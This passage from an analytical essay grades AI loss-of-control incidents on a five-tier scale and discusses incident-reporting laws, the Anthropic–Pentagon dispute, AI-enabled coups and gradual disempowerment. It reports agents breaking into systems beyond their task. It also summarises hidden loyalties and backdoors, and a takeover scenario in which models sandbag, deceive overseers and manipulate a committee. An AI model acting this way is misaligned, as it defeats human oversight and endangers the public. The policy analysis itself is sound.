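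The United States was in a stronger position because OpenAI is an American company, subject to American courts and police. The definition of the fourth tier therefore needs to specify which government counts. The most useful choice is any government with the legal and physical means to stop the developer, and graders should name it. Otherwise, one grader may be thinking of the Australian government and another of the American one, and they will grade the same event differently.

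### Control that a government never had

Australia should get a dash because it had no view of OpenAI's tests and no known means of stopping them, so it had no control to lose in the ordinary sense of the word. If OpenAI lost control because it learned of the agent's actions too late, the pattern is ––1–0 and the grade is 3, the same as on the best reading of the Hugging Face intrusion. The United States would also get a dash if it knew nothing about the tests, even though it had the power to act, which Australia seems to have lacked.

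This rule has the awkward consequence that better regulation can make an incident seem worse. Suppose two countries each have a developer whose agents break into a hospital's computers, and each developer conceals it for three months. The first country has no law on AI. The second has inspectors, requires developers to report within three days and can shut a model down, but its developer deceives the inspectors and ignores the reporting requirement. The first government never had control, so it gets a dash and the incident's grade is 3. The second had working control until the developer defeated it, so it gets a 1 and the grade is 4.

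Giving both governments a 1 would remove the anomaly, but it would also turn most undetected incidents into 4s. It is better to keep the dash and record beside the grade whether any government had a right to be told and whether it had the power to stop the system. A dash alone can look reassuring, but with these facts a reader could see that the first country had no government backstop.

The note would also show when a government gains control that it could later lose. In Europe, the Commission's enforcement powers over AI models began on 2 August 2026, after both the Medicare breach and the intrusion at Hugging Face. In a similar incident now, the Commission could lose control that it did not have in June or July.

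### Four reporting laws

An authority can't order anything until somebody tells it what has happened. Fischer and Presta (2026) compare the reporting rules in *AI Goes Off Script*, a commentary for the think tank CEPA. No US federal law clearly requires a company to report that its agents have broken out. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia have signed a White House accord that commits them to four layers of controls and audits, but American reporting duties come mostly from the states.

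California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours of discovering it if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which both take effect at the beginning of 2027, allow 72 hours and define an incident in essentially the same way as California's law. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay".

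The table applies these deadlines to the Medicare breach, counting from 12 August, when OpenAI had it on record. The resulting dates are hypothetical because two of the laws are not yet in force and the breach might not have qualified under any of them.

| Law | Deadline | Report due, if the law had applied |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53, imminent danger to life or health | 24 hours | 13 August |
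| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | 15 August |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 72 hours | 15 August |
| California, SB 53, other critical incidents | 15 days | 27 August |
| EU, AI Act | Without undue delay | No fixed date |
| What OpenAI did | | 10 September |

Even the longest fixed deadline would have produced a report two weeks earlier. But a deadline that starts at discovery could not have applied during the first 54 days, when OpenAI had not yet found the breach. A developer that monitors its agents badly can take months to discover an incident, report it the next day and still meet the deadline. If a government needs to intervene in time, requiring developers to monitor their agents might help more than shortening the deadline.

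Searching for incidents after they happen is expensive. Information Age reports that OpenAI is spending more than $500,000 a day on its search, with about 7,000 dedicated processors working through some 50 petabytes of data. The company has so far told more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents involving its agents.

A deadline also doesn't ensure that the report reaches the right government. A developer can report to the EU's AI Office without telling Services Australia. A deadline also wouldn't have shortened the nine days the news took to get from an inbox to the prime minister's office.

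### Whose control the laws count

All four laws require the developer to report. This fits the scale in one respect, because the developer is the last party below the government and often the only one with the records. Users and deployers do not have to report. Summer Yue knew what had happened to her inbox within minutes, but the company that trained the model may have had no reason to look.

In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) criticise New York's RAISE Act for identifying the models it covers by the money and computing power used to train them. They argue that this can't account for agents, whose risk depends more on how much autonomy they have, where they work and which tools they can use. A small model with access to a company's bank account may be more dangerous than a much larger one that can only answer questions.

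Models with freely available weights are another gap. When such a model runs on somebody else's computer, its developer can't see what it does and so has nothing to report. Matias and Zhang cite a June 2026 experiment in which University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. The developer of a model in such a worm would have lost control of the model, but might learn of the incident from the news. Matias and Zhang propose extending reporting to everyone in the supply chain, including deployers, which would bring the second tier into the law.

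It also matters whether these laws cover internal use, because both the Medicare breach and the Hugging Face intrusion happened while OpenAI was training or testing models. A duty that began only at a model's release would not have covered the research model in either case. A quarterly summary of catastrophic risk from internal use, one of the tasks that Carlucci and colleagues list, could help a government follow a slow build-up of risk. It would be little use for alerting the government to an incident, though, since one early in a quarter could be three months old before the summary arrives, and the Medicare breach was not a catastrophe anyway.

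The EU defines a serious incident by its consequences. As Fischer and Presta summarise the definition, an incident has to lead to death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property. The definition does not depend on who could still direct, correct or stop the system. A hospital's AI system could meet it by contributing to a patient's death while its operators had full control, whereas an agent that nobody could stop would not meet it unless it led to one of the listed harms.

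The code of practice that accompanies the EU law does define loss of control, but it doesn't specify which humans have to lose it. The code could therefore require a developer to plan for a loss of control that the law doesn't clearly require it to report.

### Why the known breakouts fall short

Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the bar in the state laws, which they attribute to the narrow definition of a critical safety incident. The known breakouts cost companies and agencies time and money, and some exposed private code or internal files, but nobody is known to have been killed or injured. Most of the reported attacks did not expose personal data either. The word "clearly" matters because no court or regulator has yet had to decide a borderline case.

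One argument for a high threshold is that it keeps regulators from being overwhelmed by trivial reports. Another is that a company that has to report every odd event may look for fewer of them. Matias and Zhang think the RAISE Act already gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting. They recommend making reports less burdensome to file and setting standards for what a report should contain, since none exist for AI incidents.

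The argument against is that governments could learn from breakouts like those so far before anyone gets hurt. PM&C's review similarly finds that the Medicare breach mattered less for its immediate effects than for what it revealed about Australia's preparedness. The breach would rate very low on a scale of harm, but on a scale of control it would be at least a 3 if awareness counts, which is high enough to interest any government.

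Criminal law does not fill the gap. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. OpenAI gave its model a research question and did not intend the break-in, so Fischer and Presta see no clear responsible party. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), Australia is weighing options for a "failure to prevent" offence. Liability would then presumably depend on whether the company took reasonable precautions, rather than whether anyone meant to attack the portal. Such an offence would also give companies a more direct reason to prevent loss of control than a duty to report incidents afterwards.

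### The European investigation

The EU is the first jurisdiction to apply such a reporting duty to a known breakout. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face intrusion to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the intrusion. The agents didn't injure anyone or disrupt critical infrastructure, and it is debatable whether the damage to Hugging Face was serious harm to property. Under the European Commission's guidelines, serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, which would cover the intrusion, but the guidelines are not binding. OpenAI could therefore argue that it volunteered the report and that the law set no standard for how complete it had to be. If that argument succeeded, the AI Office would have to rely on developers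 to volunteer reports of any breakout that didn't cause one of the listed harms.

Even if the duty to report did not apply, the Commission could still get the facts through its power to demand information, but it would have to know there was something to ask about. The Hugging Face intrusion was public before the investigation began, whereas for 83 days Australia had no reason to ask OpenAI about the Medicare portal.

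### When a developer should call the government

A year before these incidents, the American research institute RAND examined how governments might respond to an AI system that has escaped control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines loss of control as human oversight failing to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Like the European code, the definition doesn't specify whose oversight has to fail.

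They found no consistent approach to escalation in developers' published safety frameworks, and "no clear thresholds" for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. They also warned that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. A developer that waits to report an incident until it fully understands it may therefore report too late for the government to help.

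Somani and colleagues recommend that developers write well-defined escalation protocols and practise them regularly. They say governments should consider mandatory reporting of risks and incidents, and should set up channels for developers' employees to disclose problems, with protection for whistleblowers. They also recommend that developers, government departments and national AI safety institutes coordinate across sectors and borders. Finally, Somani and colleagues want governments to agree with developers on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it.

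Reporting channels for employees could be especially useful when a developer knows about an incident and the government doesn't. During the 29 days after 12 August, anyone at OpenAI who thought Australia should be told immediately would have needed a safe way to say so. Such channels would not have helped in the 54 days before that, because no one at OpenAI had yet read the records that showed the breach.

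The five-tier scale could supply one of the missing thresholds. A rule might require a developer to notify a government whenever the developer's agents have acted outside its control and affected a third party, even if no one was seriously harmed. That would have covered the Medicare breach, the Hugging Face intrusion and probably many of the incidents behind OpenAI's notices to more than 100 organisations. Governments would receive many more reports than under the present laws, and would need people who could sort the urgent ones from the rest.

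Australia's proposal is similar, because it would consider reporting of "misaligned behaviour" as well as cyber incidents. That could be even broader, since an agent can misbehave while its developer has full control of it. A threshold based on control would exclude those cases and keep the ones in which a government might have to act.

Whatever the threshold for reporting, an agency has to be ready to receive the reports. Somani and colleagues recommend exercises for developers, but an exercise that also included the agencies receiving reports would be more informative. It might have shown, before any breach, that Services Australia checked its inbox for security tips once a day and that its staff had no clear instruction to tell anyone responsible for AI.

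## Cases in which one party keeps control and another loses it

The five-tier scale treats each party as a backstop for the ones below it, which works best when they all want the same thing. When they disagree about what an AI system should do, more control for one can mean less for another. Anthropic and the US Department of Defense had such a conflict in 2026. A more extreme case is a coup in which a few people keep full control of AI systems and use them to take power from everyone else.

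### Two limits on military use

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. That autumn, while discussing a wider deployment, it asked the company to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, both of which had always been in its terms for military customers.

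Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. He also thought AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law didn't address. The Pentagon believed a supplier should not restrict the military beyond what the law requires. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

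On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since one treats Claude as a danger and the other as essential. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all business with the company.

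### The Pentagon's case

Emil Michael, an under secretary, gave the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memo. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, and that the military would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party".

Michael also cited an Anthropic executive's questioning of a contractor about the use of Claude in an operation abroad. Media reports in the court record linked the operation to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael wrote that the episode raised concern that Anthropic might disable its software. But Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use of Claude.

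Michael's most specific claim was that Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a meeting in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to either limit. A commander who has to phone a supplier during an operation lacks full control of the system. But the Pentagon would have needed to call only for the two banned uses, and the California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in military decisions.

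Joel Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the government, objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of critical AI "reserves control over lawful military uses". The worry is reasonable even if the supplier intends no harm, because a military has to plan around what its tools will do.

### The California ruling

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws (Anthropic 2026, appeal brief), so the company had to sue in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin set aside one designation on 27 August 2026.

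The evidence about control strongly favoured Anthropic. Once the company gives a model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it can't access the model, alter it, shut it down or see what military staff ask it. The model doesn't change by itself, and updating it means replacing it with a newly trained one, which cloud providers and the Pentagon test first. The national-security version of Claude records risk scores for requests, but Anthropic can't see them, and the tool that produces them can't block anything. The contract banned autonomous warfare and mass surveillance, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the bans.

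The government did not rebut this evidence. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque, and argued instead that it couldn't trust Anthropic. Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by punishing the company for its criticism of the government, and had denied it a fair process. She also found that Anthropic didn't meet the law's definition of a supply-chain risk, which refers to "an adversary" that might sabotage or subvert a system. The supposed threat was hard to believe because Michael had emailed Amodei the day after Hegseth signed the designation to say they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

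Lin's ruling protected Anthropic from wider penalties for insisting on limits on the military. It left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, so it didn't give Anthropic a right to impose those limits. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

### The appeals ruling

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, D.C. Cir. 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had ample support for treating Claude as a security risk. Anthropic admitted that it trains restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks for government users. In one case, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was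 using the ordinary commercial version. Lin had noted that Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem.

The 2018 law in this case is broader than the one in California. It covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical commentary from a trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, explains how the majority read these words. To manipulate something could simply mean to "skillfully arrange, operate, or control" it, and to deny could mean to decline to allow. The majority did not require bad intentions, because the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". On this reading, a developer can be a security risk to a customer because of its ordinary control over its own model.

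The majority also responded to the evidence that Anthropic has no kill switch. According to Bot Mutiny, the judges reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour every time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". At the hearing in May, Katsas had suggested that the Pentagon would still have a concern even if Anthropic had no kill switch, because the model is unpredictable. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

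Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the law as aimed at deliberate subversion through deception, partly because "manipulate" appears in a list with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". Anthropic had stated its limits openly in a contract. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the same label. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words described the threats it had in mind. Anthropic's lawyer had offered a simpler remedy, which was that the government could decide not to buy the model if it didn't meet the government's needs (Bloomberg, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026).

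The two rulings are compatible on the definition of a supply-chain risk, since the appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. They conflict on the government's motive. The majority, quoted at length in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), reasoned that the Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy throughout 2024 and 2025 and acted only when contract talks failed. Lin thought the talks did not explain penalties that went so far beyond ending a contract.

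On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court does not seem to have ruled on the petition by early December, so the designation remains in force.

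### Who controlled Claude

The two courts' reasoning leads to very different marks on the five-tier scale, though neither court had to decide who controlled Claude in the scale's sense. The Pentagon was running Claude for its own purposes, so it counts as the deployer, and its staff don't need a separate mark as users.

| Reading | Pattern | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon could stop its copy of Claude, and Anthropic had agreed to hand that copy over | –0–00 | 0 |
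| The Pentagon couldn't direct Claude to do everything it wanted | –1000 | 2 |
| Anthropic lost control because it couldn't reach the Pentagon's copy | –0100 | 3 |

The appeals court's reasoning fits a grade of 2, because it treats the control Anthropic kept as control the Pentagon lacked. The evidence in California points towards 0 or even 3, since the Pentagon had its own copy and Anthropic couldn't control it. A grade of 3 is the least convincing, because Anthropic gave up control of that copy by agreement, much as a carmaker does when it sells a car, and it would be odd to grade every such sale as a serious incident.

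Part of the disagreement is about which version of Claude matters. The Pentagon controlled the version it was running, and Anthropic controlled what the next one would be like. The majority was right that control over the next version gives a developer influence even without a kill switch, and this influence grows as the customer depends more on updates. But the Pentagon could test each new version and reject it, and any other developer would have the same influence over its own models. Removing Anthropic therefore shifts that influence to another developer rather than back to the Pentagon.

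The Pentagon also never had the control it was demanding, because Anthropic's terms had always banned the two uses. For those uses, the deployer should get a dash, as a government does when it cannot see a developer's tests. A model's refusal also limits control, but a customer who knows about the limit can plan for it or buy something else. A limit that a developer concealed, or added after the military had come to rely on the model, would be a better example of lost control.

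The Pentagon clearly could stop using Claude. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access immediately, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. But the military gave itself up to 180 days, which suggests that stopping would have been disruptive where Claude was already part of its systems.

The government also had power over Anthropic that no ordinary customer has. In June, Anthropic shut off access to its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after the administration imposed export controls on them (Masnick, 2026). The United States could therefore fail to get the contract it wanted as a customer and still act as a backstop above the developer. A single mark for "the government" would hide the difference between these roles, which is another reason to mark public bodies as deployers when they use AI.

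### How a few people could seize power with AI

One of Anthropic's limits would have kept a human in the "kill chain", the sequence of decisions before a lethal strike. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic-Pentagon Fight Raises AI Threat to Democracy’s Safeguard* (2026) connects this limit to protecting democracy. A human in the chain can refuse an order, including one to fire on fellow citizens, so anyone who wants to seize power by force must persuade enough people to go along.

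In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report from the research organisation Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that sufficiently advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. They describe three ways this could happen, separately or in combination.

The most direct way for a leader to take control from others is to replace people with AI systems that are loyal only to the leader. A head of government might begin by automating parts of the army and civil service for ordinary reasons, such as cost or speed. If the systems follow the leader's orders without regard to the law, each replacement removes someone who could have refused, resigned or told a journalist. Eventually the leader can order the army and civil service to ignore an election result, and few people remain who could stop it. The loyalty need not be secret, because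 the leader may be able to present it as normal obedience to the chain of command.

Hidden loyalties in AI systems would let someone take control from others without holding office. A person with enough access to a developer's training process could build a model that behaves normally in tests but secretly serves that person's interests. If the company uses the model to help build its successors, the model could pass the loyalty on to them. The company might then sell the later models to many customers, including the armed forces, who would believe they controlled the systems. The systems would act for whoever had planted the loyalty at a moment that person chose.

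A small group with exclusive access to powerful AI capabilities could take control even if AI systems weren't already running the army. If one company or government project gets far ahead, a few of its senior people could have AI systems better than any human expert at hacking, persuasion, strategy and weapons design. They could also run many copies at once, which would give them a workforce no rival could match. They might use it to discredit opponents, gain influence over officials and build military strength until nobody could resist them.

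These mechanisms depend on AI systems more capable and more widely deployed than those of 2025, and Davidson and colleagues describe a risk, not a coup anyone has attempted. The argument for hidden loyalties is the hardest to test, because a search would be expected to find nothing whether the developer was honest or a plotter had hidden the loyalty successfully. Still, the basic argument about cooperation is strong, because it requires only that AI systems obey the wrong person, not that they develop goals of their own.

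The report's argument also supports both sides of the Anthropic dispute. In his memo, Michael warned of "hidden biases or backdoors", which is close to the fear that a company could sell the military systems with hidden loyalties. Anthropic's ban on autonomous weapons would make it harder for a leader to replace soldiers who might refuse an unlawful order. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers audit models for hidden loyalties and that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. The Pentagon could have used both measures to reduce its dependence on Anthropic without labeling the company a security risk. But neither measure would stop a head of government who wanted loyal AI systems and had several suppliers willing to provide them.

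### The pattern a coup produces

In a coup by a developer's leaders, the leaders keep control of the AI systems, while the government and the public lose it. If nobody in the world can resist, the pattern is ––011 and the grade is 5. If other countries could still act together against the new regime, the pattern is ––010 and the grade is 4. Neither pattern is cumulative.

The marks also depend on who counts as "the developer" and "the government". After a successful coup, the plotters are in practice the government, and they can stop their own AI systems. A grader who treats whoever is in power as the government would therefore have to change the government's 1 back to 0 once the coup succeeds. To avoid this, the government tier should refer to the lawful authorities, including courts and parliament. For consistency, the developer tier should refer to the people with lawful authority over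 the company, such as its board.

This rule separates the following cases, assuming that other countries can still resist.

| Coup | Who keeps control | Pattern | Cumulative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A head of government uses loyal AI systems against courts and parliament | The head of government | –0–10 | No |
| A company's board and executives use their exclusive access | The company | ––010 | No |
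| An executive hides a loyalty from the company's board | The executive | ––110 | Yes |

All three cases get a 4. The last has the same pattern as an AI system that has escaped both its developer and the government for reasons of its own. The tiers don't distinguish these two cases, although in one of them somebody could stop the system with a single command.

### Misuse or loss of control

One could reasonably object that none of these coups belongs on the scale, because they are misuse of AI or concentration of power. A general who uses tanks to overthrow a president hasn't lost control of the tanks. The definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* would also exclude the coups, because somebody still controls the AI systems.

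The best reason to distinguish cases by whose control is lost is that a remedy for one kind can make another worse. Better methods for making AI systems obey would help against a system that defies everyone, but they could make a coup easier by giving the plotters systems that reliably follow their orders. Restricting a powerful model to a few trusted people makes theft less likely, but it also creates the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues worry about. A government that looked only at the grade might respond to a coup threat by giving more control to the people planning the coup.

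But the reply generalizes too quickly from the plotters to everyone else. A parliament facing an army of AI systems loyal to the plotters has clearly lost control of those systems, even if the plotters can still stop them. The event can be both misuse by the plotters and a loss of control for the parliament.

The two dangers also overlap in practice. To the rest of a company, a model with a hidden loyalty looks like a misaligned model that hides its aims, and auditors would look for many of the same signs. The plotters may not keep control for long either. If models pass a loyalty on over several generations, each helping to train the next, they may eventually stop obeying the person who planted it, which could turn a coup into a takeover with no human controller.

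### Lost control and transferred control

When a party can't stop some behaviour, it has lost control outright if no other party is directing that behaviour, and its control has been transferred if another party is. OpenAI lost control outright when its agents attacked Hugging Face, because nobody had ordered the attack. Stealing a company's model weights transfers control of that copy to the thief, and a coup transfers control from lawful authorities to the plotters.

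One party can also transfer control to another by agreement, as when Anthropic supplied a copy of Claude to the Pentagon. Such transfers are ordinary sales and should get no grade. The two limits on the Pentagon's use are a different case, because Anthropic kept its say over the uses they covered and the Pentagon had no say over those uses to transfer.

One could restrict the scale to events in which the AI system escapes everyone's direction, meaning either that nobody can stop the system or that nobody ordered the behaviour. The first definition would leave only events at the very top of the scale, excluding the agent that emptied Summer Yue's inbox. The second is much more useful and would keep the inbox case and the Hugging Face intrusion while excluding stolen models and coups.

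Limiting the scale to events in which an AI system does something no one asked for would make it more consistent, because events with similar grades would be more likely to need similar remedies. The scale would also fit the assumed order better, since the rule would exclude stolen models and most coups, which produce patterns that aren't cumulative. However, this better fit would be partly an artefact of removing the cases that don't fit, so it couldn't serve as evidence that control fails from the bottom up.

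The main drawback of the restricted scale is that it would leave out some of the worst outcomes. A permanent dictatorship enforced by obedient AI systems would get no grade, even though a deleted database would get a 1. A government relying on the scale for warnings would need a second scale for seizures of power.

The restriction would also be hard to apply when it matters most. Suppose military drones stop obeying their commanders and surround a parliament. The authorities could not tell at first whether the drones had a hidden loyalty, had been hacked or were acting on their own goals. They would need to respond before they knew whether the event was eligible for a grade.

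A better solution is to keep transfers of control without consent on the scale and to record beside the grade who now directs the system. Responders to a grade 4 case would then know to contain the AI system if the entry is "nobody", or to seek an arrest if it is an executive's name. Investigators who don't yet know who directs the system should enter a question mark and prepare for both responses.

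## How humanity could lose control suddenly or gradually

In a coup, a few people keep control of AI systems and everyone else loses it. The top tier of the scale also covers futures in which nobody keeps control. Humanity could lose control suddenly if AI systems escape their developer's control and governments can't stop them in time. It could also lose control gradually, as people hand over one kind of work and decision after another until their wishes no longer affect much, even though each AI system still follows its instructions.

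### Active and passive loss

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) makes a related distinction between active and passive loss of control. In active loss, AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control, whether or not anyone designed them to. In passive loss, people delegate important decisions to AI systems that are too opaque, complex or fast for anyone to oversee properly, or that nobody has an incentive to check. According to the report, most research has been about active loss that no one intended.

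Sources disagree about whether passive loss counts as loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* limits its chapter on loss of control to active loss and covers similar scenarios under the topic of human autonomy. Uuk and colleagues exclude passive loss and focus on AI systems that seek power, because a system that resists correction is harder to recover from than one that is merely unpredictable. That is a good reason to study active loss first, but it doesn't show that passive loss is easy to reverse. A country whose hospitals, banks and power stations all depend on AI systems may find it very hard to switch them off, even if they don't resist.

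Active loss can be gradual, and passive loss can be sudden. An AI system could undermine its overseers for years, and a government at war could hand its air defences to AI within a week.

### An escape that outruns governments

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three requirements for active loss of control. AI systems must be capable of undermining human control, they must tend to use that capability, and people must deploy them where they can do harm. To stay out of control, a system would also have to survive attempts to shut it down, for example by copying its weights to new hardware. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, imagines such systems as "self-sovereign" agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks.

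Whether a government could stop such agents would depend on how early it started. Suppose, hypothetically, that an escaped system runs on N servers and doubles that number every day, while the authorities shut down r servers a day. The number of servers the next day is then

2N − r

which is smaller than N only if r is larger than N. Suppose also that the system starts with 100 servers, that one government can shut down 300 a day, and that all governments together can shut down 1,000.

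| Days since escape | Servers, if nobody has acted yet | Can one government still win? | Can all governments together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 200 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 400 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 800 | No | Yes |
| 4 | 1,600 | No | No |

In this example, the developer loses control at the start, a single government loses it on the second day and humanity loses it on the fourth. The losses follow the order of the scale from the third tier upwards. The first two tiers, user and deployer, are marked with dashes because an escaped copy has neither, so the pattern goes from ––100 to ––110 to ––111. But the government and humanity have only days in which to step in, and news of the Medicare breach took nine days to get from an inbox to the Australian prime minister's office.

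The example is pessimistic in one respect. The most capable agents depend on a few cloud providers, which could cut off thousands of copies at once if they recognised the agents' traffic. An escape would be much harder to stop if the agents could run on hardware scattered among many owners.

### A developer captured from inside

In the best-known detailed scenario of an AI takeover, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), the takeover starts inside the developer's data centre. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses an AI system called Agent-4 to do most of its research. By September 2027, 300,000 copies are running at about 50 times human speed. OpenBrain's training has rewarded success at tasks much more than honesty, and Agent-4's goals have come to differ from the company's. Agent-4 has no reason to leave the data centre, because OpenBrain trusts it to design its successor,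 and it plans to make that successor serve Agent-4's goals.

The company's safety researchers notice that adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its work on some safety problems, as if it had been holding back. Probes of its internal workings also detect thoughts of deception and takeover. In October, somebody leaks the researchers' memo to the press, and the US government sets up a committee with the company's leaders. Some researchers want to stop using Agent-4. Others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a Chinese rival is only two months behind. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using it, and a few quick fixes make the warning signs disappear.

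In November, OpenBrain starts using the successor, Agent-5, which is very good at office politics. It ensures that the committee sees evidence that encourages trust and nothing that would prompt a halt. By December, senior officials consult it for hours a day. People could probably still switch it off if they tried, but in the scenario this is probably the last month in which they have a plausible chance of controlling their own future. In 2028, Agent-5 goes on sale to the public, while officials accept almost all its recommendations. A year later, it and its Chinese counterpart arrange a sham peace treaty under which a single joint system replaces both. In mid-2030, that system kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

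| Date in the scenario | Situation | Pattern | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2027, before the discovery | Agent-4 secretly works against OpenBrain, and the government doesn't know | ––1–0 | 3 |
| October 2027 | The company and the government have seen the evidence and can still shut Agent-4 down | ––000 | 0 |
| November 2027 | Agent-5 deceives the joint committee | ––110 | 4 |
| 2028 | Nobody can stop Agent-5, but it serves its customers well | 00111 | 5 |
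| Mid-2030 | Almost everyone is dead | 11111 | 5 |

These marks follow the rule that control requires awareness. The grade falls from 3 to 0 when the company discovers the problem, then jumps to 4. The developer and the government lose control together because they sit on the same committee and believe the same false evidence. A government that relies on the developer's information is therefore a weak safeguard when the developer loses control.

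Users and deployers are the last to lose control. In 2028, a business that buys access to Agent-5 gets excellent service, and nothing in the scenario suggests that Agent-5 ignores a customer's request to stop, so the pattern of losses that year is not cumulative. Anyone watching for disobedient products would have seen nothing wrong for two years after the top three tiers had lost control.

The scenario also combines active and passive loss. Agent-5 deceives its overseers, but it gains most of its power because officials find its advice useful and stop questioning it. Kokotajlo and colleagues say the story would work even if Agent-5 were only as persuasive as a typical corporate lobbyist.

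AI 2027 is based on trends, expert feedback and about 25 tabletop exercises, and it presents its scenario as one possible future among many. It says the forecast is much less grounded after 2026, and that AI development in 2027 could plausibly go up to five times slower or faster. The outcome also depends on one close vote. In one of the scenario's two endings, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds a superintelligence that obeys a committee of company leaders and government officials, so control passes to a small group of people rather than to an AI.

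That vote might be even harder to win in a closer race. AI Futures Project's follow-up, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), gives OpenBrain two strong American competitors only one month behind. A company in that position could lose its lead by pausing for a few weeks to investigate a warning.

### Losing influence without a takeover

Humanity could lose control gradually without any AI system deceiving anyone. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that economies, cultures and states have always needed people. People influence them deliberately by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also influence them by being necessary, since a state that starves its workers soon loses tax revenue and soldiers. If AI systems do the work instead, both kinds of influence weaken.

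In the economy, companies replace staff with AI because it is cheaper and faster, and those that insist on close human oversight fall behind. Pay for labour has been around 60% of US GDP for over a century, and most consumers get their spending money from wages. In one model that Kulveit and colleagues discuss, wages rise early in automation but collapse before it is complete. Companies would then have less reason to make what people want and more reason to serve whoever or whatever has the money.

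In culture, AI systems produce a growing share of what people read, watch and believe, and they increasingly choose what spreads. Ideas that badly harmed their followers used to die out because they depended on those followers to pass them on. An idea that AI systems pass on could survive no matter how much it harmed people.

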